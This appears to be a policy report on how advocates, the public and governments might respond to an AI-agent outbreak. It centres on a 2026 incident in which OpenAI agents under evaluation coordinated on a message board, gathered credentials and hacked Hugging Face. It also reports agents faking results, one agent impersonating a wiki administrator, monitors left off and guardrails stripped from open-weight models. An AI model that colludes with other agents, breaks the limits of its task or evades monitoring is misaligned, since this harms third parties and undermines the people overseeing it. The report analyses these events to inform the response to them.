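The US government had not adopted a general ban by the autumn. Officials had discussed sanctions and other limits on Chinese models, but reportedly preferred to target particular models (The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*). In August the White House left open models out of its voluntary plan for vetting advanced AI, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight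 Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that as of October the US had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model for risks including hacking and loss of human control, and making access to the US market depend on the results. This would give foreign developers a reason to test before publishing. It would not stop a launcher from downloading a model that failed the tests from a site abroad. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to work.

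Restrictions could still delay the next, more capable open-weight models, which might matter a great deal if defenders used the time to patch the weaknesses that agents exploit. But officials could not honestly promise that restrictions would prevent another outbreak. After an outbreak, they should ask when the launcher obtained the weights and whether the proposed rule would have stopped that download. If the launcher had used a model published a year earlier, a new limit on publication would have come too late, and patching the machines that the agents entered would do more to prevent the next outbreak.

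## Deciding whether to call an outbreak evidence of misalignment

Reporters covering an outbreak would soon ask safety advocates, who research the dangers of AI or campaign about them, whether this was what the field had been warning about. In the first days, the advocates would probably know roughly what the agents were doing to victims' machines, but not who had launched them or with what instructions. An advocate who answered "Yes, this is misalignment" could be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

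| Claim | Evidence it needs | How well the Hugging Face intrusion supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intended what the agents did | The agents' instructions, or an admission by the launcher | Very well |
| This model is misaligned | The same tendency across many tasks and settings, preferably from rerunning the model | Fairly well for OpenAI's test conditions, poorly for ordinary use |
| Present methods of alignment fail | Similar failures at several developers despite serious efforts to prevent them | Partly, alongside the other incidents of 2026 |
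| A catastrophe is nearer | An earlier forecast, and a reason for the event to change it | Experts disagree |

### From unintended harm to catastrophe

Software can cause harm that nobody intended without containing any AI. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) retells how Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program in November 1988. It spread more than he intended, and within a day it had infected some 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Nobody would call the Morris worm misaligned, because it contained no model to align. An AI outbreak could also come from a mistake in the software around the model, such as a script that kept starting new agents.

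OpenAI's admission of 21 July settled the question of intent in the Hugging Face attack. The next day, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research. He called the attack a reason "to take loss of control seriously" because it had no human in the loop, nobody had intended it and it had done real harm. Those reasons support his conclusion. He also said that society does not know how to build such agents fully safely, but that is a claim about methods and needs more evidence than one incident.

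Calling the model itself misaligned means claiming that it has a lasting tendency to behave this way. Two innocent explanations would be that OpenAI had trained the main model simply to comply with every request, or had built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. As far as METR's team could tell, OpenAI had done neither. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the message board at the time also joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 of them ever used the board. Most of those had an impossible task and had come across other agents looking for a way to cheat, so their situation mattered a great deal.

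OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its customers are better protected. The forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the attack, that layers of guardrails make models seem aligned when they are not deeply aligned. The drop fits both views, because it shows that the protections work on this test and that much of the good behaviour depends on them. Whoever launches an outbreak could remove the protections, so an advocate would have good reason to care how the model behaves without them.

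Many commentators quickly generalized from this model to all current training methods. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argued that developers need to fix the way they train models and do not know how. The best support for this view is that the problem recurs. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. These incidents show a pattern but not how often it occurs, because developers run many millions of tasks.

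The July incident was also partly a failure to use available methods. OpenAI had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on this test. OpenAI believes the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outbreak might be even weaker evidence about alignment methods. If whoever launched the agents had stripped the guardrails from an open-weight model, the outbreak would show that people can undo alignment training, which is a serious problem but a different one from the training not working.

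Some people immediately warned of catastrophe. In the first days, Common Dreams quoted an expert asking what more evidence anyone needed that catastrophic risk was "a real and present danger to us all". More specific forecasts followed in September, two of which Franzen (2026) cites in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Dario Amodei wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. An outbreak would bear directly on Amodei's forecast but much less on Hubinger's, since agents that control a lot of computers are still a long way from being able to kill everyone.

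An event should change a forecast only to the extent that it was unexpected. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that nothing about the attack was conceptually new or surprising. If so, the attack vindicates his earlier view but gives him little reason to think a catastrophe is nearer than he already believed. People who had thought such an attack impossible should change their forecasts much more.

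Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was surprised, and wrote in a personal essay in late August that the incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. Her scale runs from the typical cheating of six months before the attack, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers, to a takeover that begins inside an AI company. It tracks how many agents take part, how well they cooperate, how ambitious their aims are and how much they deceive. The figure is neither a probability nor a claim that the agents had half succeeded in taking over.

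Cotra had studied the records closely, so her impression deserves attention. But nobody can check the 50% figure, because the scale has no units and nobody has seen its far end. Her forecast is easier to test. She thinks that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be *capable* of keeping a hidden foothold inside an AI company, though she did not predict a takeover by then.

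### The quarrel over "rogue"

Between July and October, some articles insisted that AI agents had gone rogue and others insisted that they had not, but much of the dispute was about the word "rogue". Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics, argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue. He says that software with a fixed objective and no stated limits will try every way to reach it. Justin Cappos explains the attack in nearly the same way in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, although the headline above his explanation describes the model as going "rogue". He says that models pursue a goal by any available means unless somebody trains them otherwise.

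Oli Buckley, the Loughborough expert who blamed the design of the test, also rejected the word "misalignment", arguing that the models had not developed an agenda of their own. Haggstrom accepted nearly all of Buckley's facts but found his framing misleading, because by the same reasoning the paperclip maximiser would not be misaligned. This imaginary AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible and destroys the world in the process, without ever abandoning its assigned goal. Alexander uses the same example to argue that misalignment was always going to look like an AI "only doing what it was told".

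A writer can reject the word "rogue" without playing down the danger. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait. He still treats the incidents as serious, and notes that agents on the German wiki posed as its administrator by replacing one letter of the username with a near-identical Cyrillic one. Azhar avoids the argument by saying that the risk does not depend on whether models have agency, volition or consciousness, and an advocate could safely do the same. "Rogue" has also become too vague to be much use. Live Science, for example, ran a headline about 32 ways AI can go rogue, starting with hallucinated answers.

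Other disagreements were about facts:

- **Whether the agents were doing their job.** The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that getting round internet restrictions and hacking servers are exactly what systems in this test are designed to do. METR's account of the instructions contradicts this, because OpenAI told the agents to use one specified flaw and nothing else. It also weakens Desai's point about unstated limits, although METR does not describe an explicit ban on attacking other companies.
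- **Whether agents can question a plan.** Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that language models extend whatever story they are in and cannot step back from it. Some agents did step back, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined. But OpenAI also describes an agent that paused because it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on once another agent had posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. The evidence suggests that the ability exists and is fragile.
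- **Whether the agents sought power.** ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, reports the researcher Herbie Bradley's view that cheating on a test does not imply *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that capable agents will seek resources and self-preservation whatever their final goal. The article adds that OpenAI's models showed none of it.

ndurner was writing before the August reports, which support only half of that last claim. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group, which looks a lot like seeking resources. They showed little interest in preserving themselves, since several crashed their own runs to help others. When Hugging Face finally shut them out, the agents that METR describes waited, or told the others that the stolen credentials no longer worked. Agents behaving like that would not last long in an outbreak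 unless their launcher told them to.

ndurner also passes on a handy pair of labels for the difference between forbidden means and ends of the agents' own: *means-misaligned* and *ends-misaligned*. Calling the Hugging Face agents means-misaligned would have avoided much of the quarrel.

Alexander also reports that the economist Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as at Hugging Face, from a truly rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. This use of "rogue" is clearer than most, but an advocate could not use it to decide whether an outbreak was misalignment. Agents could spread and hide because a criminal gang ordered them to, which would be misuse.

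### Reasons to speak in the first days

An advocate who waits a month before calling an outbreak evidence of misalignment might find that lawmakers have moved on. Some experts had long expected governments to act only after a real accident, which Kahn and Forlini called a "Three Mile Island for AI". One day after OpenAI's disclosure, Connor Leahy of the campaign group Control AI said people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit", and Representative Greg Casar had called for mandatory safety testing.

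New disclosures kept the subject alive in 2026. By late September, *The Other AIs* (Houser, 2026) described a wave of alarm big enough to get even Washington's attention, though a bipartisan safety bill had stalled. An outbreak would probably produce even more disclosures, because the agents would keep finding new victims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge thought that the July attack might not lead to regulation on its own but would add to a series of wake-up moments. If he is right, an advocate who misses the first week still has other chances.

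**Others will explain the outbreak first.** Developers and security firms would give interviews from the first hour, and a mistaken explanation can last. Platformer notes that people believed OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive until the August reports, five weeks later. It took the transcripts to overturn that explanation, and no advocate had them in July, so competing guesses would not have helped. An advocate can keep a premature explanation from being accepted by pointing out what nobody has yet established.

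**The event matches a published prediction.** Alexander calls the attack "textbook-perfect" and argues that it fits the scenario in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* predicted that training models to complete tasks would give them goals based on success, which they would then pursue in unintended ways. Such a match is evidence of misalignment only if other explanations predicted something different. Anyone might have expected a model with reduced guardrails to hack during a hacking test. The safety researchers' distinctive prediction was that agents would knowingly break rules to succeed.

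In July, Alexander could not check whether OpenAI's agents knew they were breaking the rules, because OpenAI had not released their reasoning. He relied instead on a case at Anthropic, where a tool for reading a model's internal activity had shown Claude Mythos planning to hide what it had done after it found an answer key. He acknowledged that this shows only that a model can know it is breaking the rules. METR's transcripts later showed that many of OpenAI's agents knew they were.

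Safety researchers have predicted that misaligned agents would copy themselves and gather resources, but agents would do the same if a criminal or a prankster had told them to. Until somebody knows what instructions the agents were given, this behavior is poor evidence for or against misalignment.

### Reasons to wait

**A person may turn out to have launched the agents.** Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, was preparing a briefing on the Hugging Face attack when OpenAI's announcement "completely reframed the entire situation" (Mogull, 2026, *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*). The reverse could happen after an outbreak if an advocate blamed the AI and police announced an arrest a day later.

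But finding a launcher does not by itself refute misalignment. OpenAI was the launcher in July, and learning this made the case for misalignment much stronger. An advocate should therefore wait to learn what instructions the agents were given rather than who launched them. Both may stay unknown, so it would be sensible to decide in advance how long to wait and what to say if nothing has emerged by then.

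**A retraction damages credibility.** Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that people had often dismissed warnings about misalignment as science fiction. A false alarm during an outbreak would give them another reason to dismiss such warnings. Reporters might also stop calling the people who raised it, and other advocates would lose credibility for a mistake they had not made.

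Denying misalignment too early carries a similar risk. Anthropic took that risk over Claude's break-ins and later had to call Claude's actions misaligned. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, described the same incidents as a "context problem", meaning that even when a rule is clear, the agent has to understand when it applies. That interpretation was reasonable on the early evidence. Advocates who say what would change their minds can revise a claim without withdrawing it.

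**"Rogue" may excuse the company.** Higgins objected that the word lets companies escape responsibility. Desai and the security firm Bitdefender made much the same point, and Houser added that talk of AI's unprecedented power helps AI companies raise money.

This is a strong reason to avoid the word "misalignment", but only a weak reason to avoid discussing the subject. Saying that a car's brakes failed does not excuse the manufacturer. In the same post, OpenAI described its models' actions as misaligned and listed the safeguards it had not applied. An advocate can also mention the AI's behavior and the company's responsibility in one sentence, which makes it harder for a reporter to quote only the part about the AI.

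### How sure an advocate should be

The choice can be put as a simple bet. Suppose that speaking early and being right gains the advocate's cause $b$, that having to retract costs it $c$, and that silence counts as zero. If $p$ is the probability that the claim is right, speaking is the better bet when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a retraction costs three times as much as a correct early claim gains, the threshold is $3/(1+3)$, or 75%.

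On 17 July, Hugging Face was still assuming that an outsider had turned a model against it. An advocate might reasonably have put the chance that nobody intended the attack at 20%, far too low to speak. By 22 July OpenAI had confessed, and 95% would have been a cautious estimate. The chance that present methods of alignment fail might have been 50% or 60% on both days. The same advocate should then have been ready to make one claim and not the other. (These percentages are illustrative.)

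The formula leaves out several things, and the cost of silence is probably the most important. If the agents really are pursuing aims of their own and nobody says so, officials may treat the outbreak as an ordinary crime and relax after an arrest, while the copies keep spreading. Let $s$ be the loss from staying silent about a claim that is true. The threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c+s}$$

With $c$ still three times $b$, and $s$ twice $b$, it falls from 75% to 50%.

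The chance to speak later pushes the other way. Suppose that investigators will publish the agents' instructions in a week, and that a correct claim will then still be worth 80% of what it is worth today. Speaking now gains only the other 20% and still risks the whole cost of a retraction. Leaving $s$ aside, the threshold rises to

$$p > \frac{c}{0.2\,b+c} = \frac{3}{3.2} \approx 94\%$$

So the advocate should ask whether decisive evidence is likely to arrive soon. If a developer has admitted launching the agents and promised to release its logs, waiting a week does little harm. If the agents run on an open-weight model and nobody has found the machine they started on, the evidence may take months or never come, and the lower threshold is more appropriate.

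Much of the harm from a mistake would also fall on other people. If an advocate wrongly announced that the agents had their own aims, police might put less effort into finding the person who launched them.

The advocate's estimate of $p$ also needs checking, because someone who has predicted an event for years will easily see it in ambiguous facts. If only 60% of the claims an advocate feels 80% sure about turn out to be right, the advocate is below the 75% threshold without knowing it. A colleague could help by arguing for the crime account before the interview.

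Finally, the formula leaves out the advocate's choice of wording. A narrower claim is more likely to be right and easier to correct.

### Two sample statements

Both of these are for the third day of an outbreak with no known launcher. The first claims too much:

> "Rogue AI is loose on the internet and fighting to survive. This is the misalignment we have always predicted. It proves that nobody knows how to control these systems, and it means that a catastrophe could be months away."

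Nobody has established that the agents are "fighting to survive". A single outbreak cannot prove that every method of control fails, and no forecast supports "months away". The statement also includes no action for officials to take. If police arrested a student the next day and found a prompt ordering the agents to spread, the first half of the statement would look foolish and many people would ignore the rest.

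The second is proportionate:

> "AI agents are copying themselves onto computers without the owners' permission, and nobody yet knows who started them or with what instructions. If someone ordered this, it is a crime, and it shows how much damage one person can now do with AI. If nobody ordered it, it is a serious case of misalignment, and whoever launched the agents is still accountable for it. We could learn which it is from the original instructions and the agents' logs. Anyone who has them should preserve them and give them to independent investigators today."

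This statement would not need correcting after the student's arrest, and it still raises the possibility of misalignment on the third day. The advocate could strengthen it as evidence came in. If the instructions set a limited, harmless task, that would support saying that nobody intended the spread. If investigators reran the model with differently worded instructions and it spread again, the advocate could start to say that this model is misaligned. Similar results with models from several developers would be a reason to talk about current methods.

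Reporters usually print one sentence of a statement like this, perhaps the one that mentions misalignment. The advocate should therefore keep the "if" in the same sentence as the claim it limits.

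## Predicting whom the public will blame

People who read that one sentence would start assigning blame long before investigators finished. Their judgements would influence which companies legislators pursued, how jurors saw a lawsuit and perhaps whether someone who had launched the agents was too frightened to come forward. Psychologists have studied for years how people blame humans and machines, mostly using stories about cars, robots and hiring software.

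### Cause, blame and liability

In a typical experiment, participants read a *vignette*, a short invented story in which something goes wrong. Researchers write several versions that differ in one detail, such as whether an employee or a robot made the decision, and show each version to a different group. Participants then rate how far the character caused, intended or foresaw the harm, or how much blame or punishment the character deserves. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between their ratings probably comes from the detail that changed.

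A common measure of that difference is Cohen's $d$, the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

People often confuse three judgements that need separate questions. *Causal responsibility* is how much someone's conduct contributed to the harm. *Blame* is moral criticism, and it also depends on what the person intended, knew and could have avoided. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate victims or accept punishment. A volunteer who ran a village choir's unpatched server would be one cause of an outbreak if the server passed agents on to other machines, but few people would blame them. A company can be liable for a defective product even if nobody there meant any harm.

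### When an agent chooses the crime

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on a story much closer to an outbreak than a car crash is. A user gives an AI system a task, and the AI hacks bank accounts. British and American participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not require them to blame another less. The first experiment had 50 participants and the later ones had about 160 each. These are the average blame ratings from the second and third:

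| What happens in the story | Blame on the person | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person orders an AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| A person asks an AI to make money, and the AI chooses to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| An AI decides by itself to seek power, and hacks banks to pay for it | 49 | 73 |
| An AI orders a person to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 57 |
| An AI asks a person to make money, and the person chooses to hack banks | 94 | 26 |

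Whoever chose the crime usually got the most blame. A launcher who ordered agents to spread would therefore probably get far more blame than the agents, while a launcher who gave them a harmless task would get less.

An AI that sought power for itself drew no more blame than one that picked a criminal way to make money for its user. Safety researchers care a great deal about whether an AI is pursuing its own aims or using harmful means to serve its user, but the difference may hardly affect whom the public blames.

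In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer had skipped its security tests. In the other, it had found that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions and judged it about equally harshly. But the user's instructions also differed, ordering the hacking in one version and asking only for money in the other, so the similar judgments don't show that people consider ignoring a test result no worse than skipping the test. Adding the developer led participants to see the user as less of a cause but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

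The last experiment split the AI into a language model that made the plans and an agent program that carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the agent program 79 points of blame, the model 70 and the user 28. The user had received 50 when the AI was a single system. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and the later one was about eight years older on average, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The result still suggests that a news report listing every component of an outbreak's agents could lead readers to put less blame on the person who launched them.

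Vague instructions may also make it easier to launch something harmful. For *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but more than 80% cheated when they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. The experiment didn't measure how others judge people who delegate this way. In Carro and Lagnado's ratings, however, the user who asked only for money got 37 points less blame than the one who ordered the hacking, which suggests that onlookers might be lenient. They would probably be harsher if messages showed that a launcher had expected a crime and avoided mentioning it.

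### Whether people go easier on machines

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 Americans about a farm that uses a polluting fertiliser. The character in charge was an employee, a company or a robot. Whether the character knew about the pollution mattered most, explaining 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained. The type of character explained only 4%. When local people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, which they blamed about equally.

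Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, found a similar difference among 3,315 Americans who read about harm in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish averaged 2.41 for humans and 1.42 for AI programs and robots.

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies about a company that rejected women. In one of them, with 770 participants, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when an algorithm had marked the women down and 73 when a human had ($d = 0.42$). Participants also saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's decisions, and this statistically accounted for the gap in outrage.

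Other experiments found the opposite. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants blamed robots more than humans for giving the same moral advice. The difference was clearest when the adviser recommended doing nothing ($d \approx 0.56$). *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who saw more sexism behind an algorithm's discrimination than behind a human's. Bigman worked on both sets of discrimination studies, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the conflicting results.

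In Carro and Lagnado's study, a human who chose to hack banks got 94 points of blame and an AI that made the same choice got 74, which agrees with the farm and punishment studies. The AI also got more blame than its user, but this doesn't contradict those studies, because the AI and the user had done different things. People therefore seem somewhat more lenient towards a machine than towards a human who does the same thing, though the studies of advice and sexism are good reasons not to rely on this.

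Leniency towards an algorithm does not always extend to the company using it. In one of Bigman and colleagues' studies, outrage at the company averaged 65 when an algorithm had discriminated and 60 when a human had, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another, 225 men judged the company less liable if an algorithm was at fault than if a human was (49 against 67, $d = 0.61$). However, they were judging a claim of *intentional* discrimination, which requires a motive. Victims of an outbreak could instead accuse a developer of carelessness, so the result is weak evidence that the developer would escape liability.

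### The nearest human and the guilty machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the idea of a *moral crumple zone*, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system's failure, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in a confusing situation that they had little practice with because of automation. Much of the public criticism focused on the pilots.

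In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues tested how people assign blame when a human and a machine share control of a car. Participants read stories in which the car killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, they blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants blamed the machine less if it shared control with a human. A machine acting as main driver had an average blame rating of 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human. This difference disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

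Awad and colleagues averaged the ratings of the car and its manufacturer, so the reduction in blame they found with a human backup applies to the two combined. They connect the finding to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016. Rumours spread that the dead driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but further investigation found no evidence of this.

In an outbreak, the moral crumple zone could be an on-call engineer, a contractor's technician or an administrator who had postponed an update. OpenAI's responders, who advised in June that the hacking test could continue after an alert, would be obvious candidates. They made a mistake, but blaming only them would overlook the managers who had approved a test with weak containment. Someone who launched agents and ordered them to spread would not be a moral crumple zone, because that person chose to cause the harm.

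Carro and Lagnado's developer experiment suggests a limit to the effect. The user who asked for money also left the AI unsupervised, but seemed less of a cause when the story included the developer. People know that drivers have a duty to watch the road, but they may not think that someone who gives an AI a chore has a similar duty to watch the AI. According to TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’*, only one in seven Britons fears that AI agents could get them into legal trouble.

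The opposite worry is that blaming the AI protects its maker. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public's desire to punish AI, describes the argument that companies could assign responsibility to an AI whose punishment would achieve nothing, and connects this to "agency laundering". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues apply a similar argument to the Hugging Face intrusion in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), as Desai did in objecting to the word "rogue". They warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour could end up building OpenAI's defence.

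This language did not stop officials from pursuing OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a group of states acting jointly and, separately, the attorneys general of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana. But officials cannot subpoena an agent, so their choice of target is poor evidence of whom the public blames. Officials investigating a company can also spend most of their time on the model and neglect what managers decided.

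A developer benefits when the public mistakenly blames the nearest human or the machine, though the two mistakes have opposite effects on that human. Both can follow the same incident, if one newspaper pursues a careless engineer and another describes a rebellious AI.

### What "the agents decided" would do

A reporter could write that "the agents decided" to break into a hospital or that "the company's software" broke into it. The first wording suggests a mind, and people blame machines more when the machines seem to understand what they are doing. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 Americans about a farm robot that knowingly took a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. Participants blamed the robot substantially more if it had concepts of pollution and human health and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. Adding something like emotions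 made no further difference.

People blamed the company that used the robot slightly less when the robot was more sophisticated, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance ($p = 0.055$). Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo that found a similar shift, in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

These experiments concern what people think an AI can do, and a reporter's choice of verb might have much less influence. One of Bigman and colleagues' studies comes closer to testing wording. In it, 737 participants received one of two descriptions of a hiring algorithm, either as forming tastes and opinions like a person or as a mathematical tool. Participants given the humanlike description rated the algorithm as more prejudiced (60 versus 46, $d = 0.43$), but outrage was 52 in both groups. Bigman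 and colleagues suggest that humanlike language also makes people more trusting and forgiving, which could have cancelled out the effect of the apparent prejudice.

"The agents decided" would therefore probably increase blame on the agents and might slightly reduce blame on the launcher. Its effect on blame for the developer is harder to predict. "The company's software" would at least remind readers that a company was involved, but it could be unfair. If a student had launched the agents on a company's open-weight model, the phrase would leave out the student and suggest that the company was running the software.

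*OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) names the developer and makes its models the actors, so readers could easily blame both. A fair sentence about the student would be only a little longer: "AI agents that a student launched, using a model published by the company, broke into a hospital."

### If nobody finds the launcher

The philosopher John Danaher uses the term *retribution gap* for cases where people want to punish a wrongdoer but there is no suitable one to punish. Lima and colleagues found signs of such a gap. Their participants wanted to punish AI programs and robots to some degree, but on average did not believe that punishment would deter the machines or satisfy the wish for retribution. Shutting down every copy of an agent might therefore stop an outbreak without satisfying people who wanted someone held responsible.

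Some of that anger would probably shift to whoever investigators could name. In Stuart and Kneer's study, participants blamed the robot that knew about the pollution slightly less when people fell ill than when heavy rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest, only as a hypothesis, that real harm may make people look for a human who is "really" responsible.

If the agents ran on an open-weight model, the first name available would often be the developer's, because investigators could identify the model long before they traced whoever launched the agents. The public could then blame the developer instead of the launcher, whether or not releasing the model had added much to the risk.

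A developer's reputation would also matter. Bigman and colleagues told some participants that a company known for mistreating women had programmed the discriminatory algorithm, and told others that an egalitarian company had. Participants were much more outraged at the algorithm when the company was sexist ($d = 0.79$), perhaps partly because they disliked the company in general. If the same thing happened in an outbreak, people who already distrusted Chinese companies might be quicker to blame a Chinese developer than an American one that had published an equally capable model.

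The public could also blame governments. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of US voters want a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. People who hold the government responsible for control would have an obvious reason to blame it if control failed, especially if they had nobody else to blame.

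### From one car to thousands of copies

Applied to an outbreak, this research supports some predictions better than others:

| What people believe | Who would probably get the most blame | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher ordered the agents to spread | The launcher | Good, because experiments with a criminal AI agent tested a similar order |
| The launcher set a harmless task | The agents and their developer | Fair, though the launcher's share would depend on how careless the task seemed |
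| A developer lost control of its own test | The developer, and perhaps the staff who missed warnings | Fair for the developer, weaker for the staff, because it relies on stories about drivers |
| Nobody knows who launched the agents | The developer of the model on infected machines | Weak, because no experiment tested it |

The second column depends on what people believe happened. Vignettes tell participants who did what, but in an outbreak developers, officials and campaigners would argue about that for months. Companies would also be trying to avoid blame, which no character in a vignette does. An early false account could lead people to blame the wrong party, even if they judged that account the same way participants judge a vignette.

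A car has one manufacturer and usually one driver, whereas an outbreak could involve whoever launched the agents, the developers of two models, the maker of an agent program and thousands of owners of badly protected machines. Carro and Lagnado's last experiment suggests that adding components reduces blame on the user. But Lima and colleagues' participants held the manufacturer and other associated parties responsible to a similar degree, which suggests that blaming one party need not reduce the blame on another. Nobody knows which pattern would hold with thousands of parties.

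The hiring experiments are a particularly doubtful guide. People were lenient towards the algorithm largely because they did not think it was prejudiced against women, and prejudice would have little to do with an outbreak. Agents also leave behind written reasoning that newspapers could print, and some of it looks very much like a guilty motive, such as the Hugging Face attacker's remark that "peers doing it. We should continue".

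Most participants also had nothing at stake, since they were rating harm to strangers for a small payment. Someone who had lost a business to the agents might be much angrier, and could become even angrier if the copies kept spreading after the launcher's arrest. Familiarity with AI might have the opposite effect. Bigman and colleagues found that, among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at a human and at an algorithm.

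Polls could answer some of these questions quickly, but pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans whom they blame for the Hugging Face intrusion. The October polls asked mainly about regulation and the pace of development, and someone who wants stricter rules for companies could still blame the agents, the engineers or the government for a particular attack. In the first week of an outbreak, a pollster could ask separately who caused it, who deserves blame and who should pay. To measure how much wording matters when the event is real, the pollster could tell half the sample that "the agents decided" to spread and the other half that "the company's software" spread.

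## Deciding which public body should lead the response

Governments would have to choose a public body to lead the response long before anyone could prove what had caused the outbreak. The explanation officials believed in the first days would influence their choice, because each explanation points to a different kind of body. The chosen body would then ask the questions it was set up to ask, and could easily miss evidence for the other explanations.

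| Account officials believe | Body it points to | What that body can usually do | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime or prank | Police and prosecutors | Seize servers and money, compel records, arrest people | Staff to repair thousands of networks, and reach abroad without foreign help |
| Foreign attack | Intelligence and defence agencies | Spy on foreign networks and disrupt them | Evidence it can publish, and power over companies at home |
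| Badly protected machines | Civilian cyber agency | Warn defenders, share technical indicators, help victims recover | Power to arrest anyone or, in most cases, to make private owners patch |
| Faulty or recklessly released model | AI regulator | Demand documents, inspect the model, fine the developer, restrict sales | Control over copies already running elsewhere |

Responders would need most of these powers whatever caused the outbreak. Whether the agents came from a spy or a student, victims would need the same warnings and investigators would have to examine the model.

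### The American division of labour

The United States has had a general plan for serious hacking incidents since July 2016. Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued and which appears as the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), assigns agencies by the job they do and has them work at the same time:

- *Threat response* covers investigating the attack, collecting evidence, attributing it and disrupting it. The Justice Department leads, through the FBI.
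- *Asset response* covers helping victims protect and repair their systems, and finding others at risk. The Department of Homeland Security leads, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
- *Intelligence support* covers combining what different agencies know and identifying gaps. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) leads, through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center.

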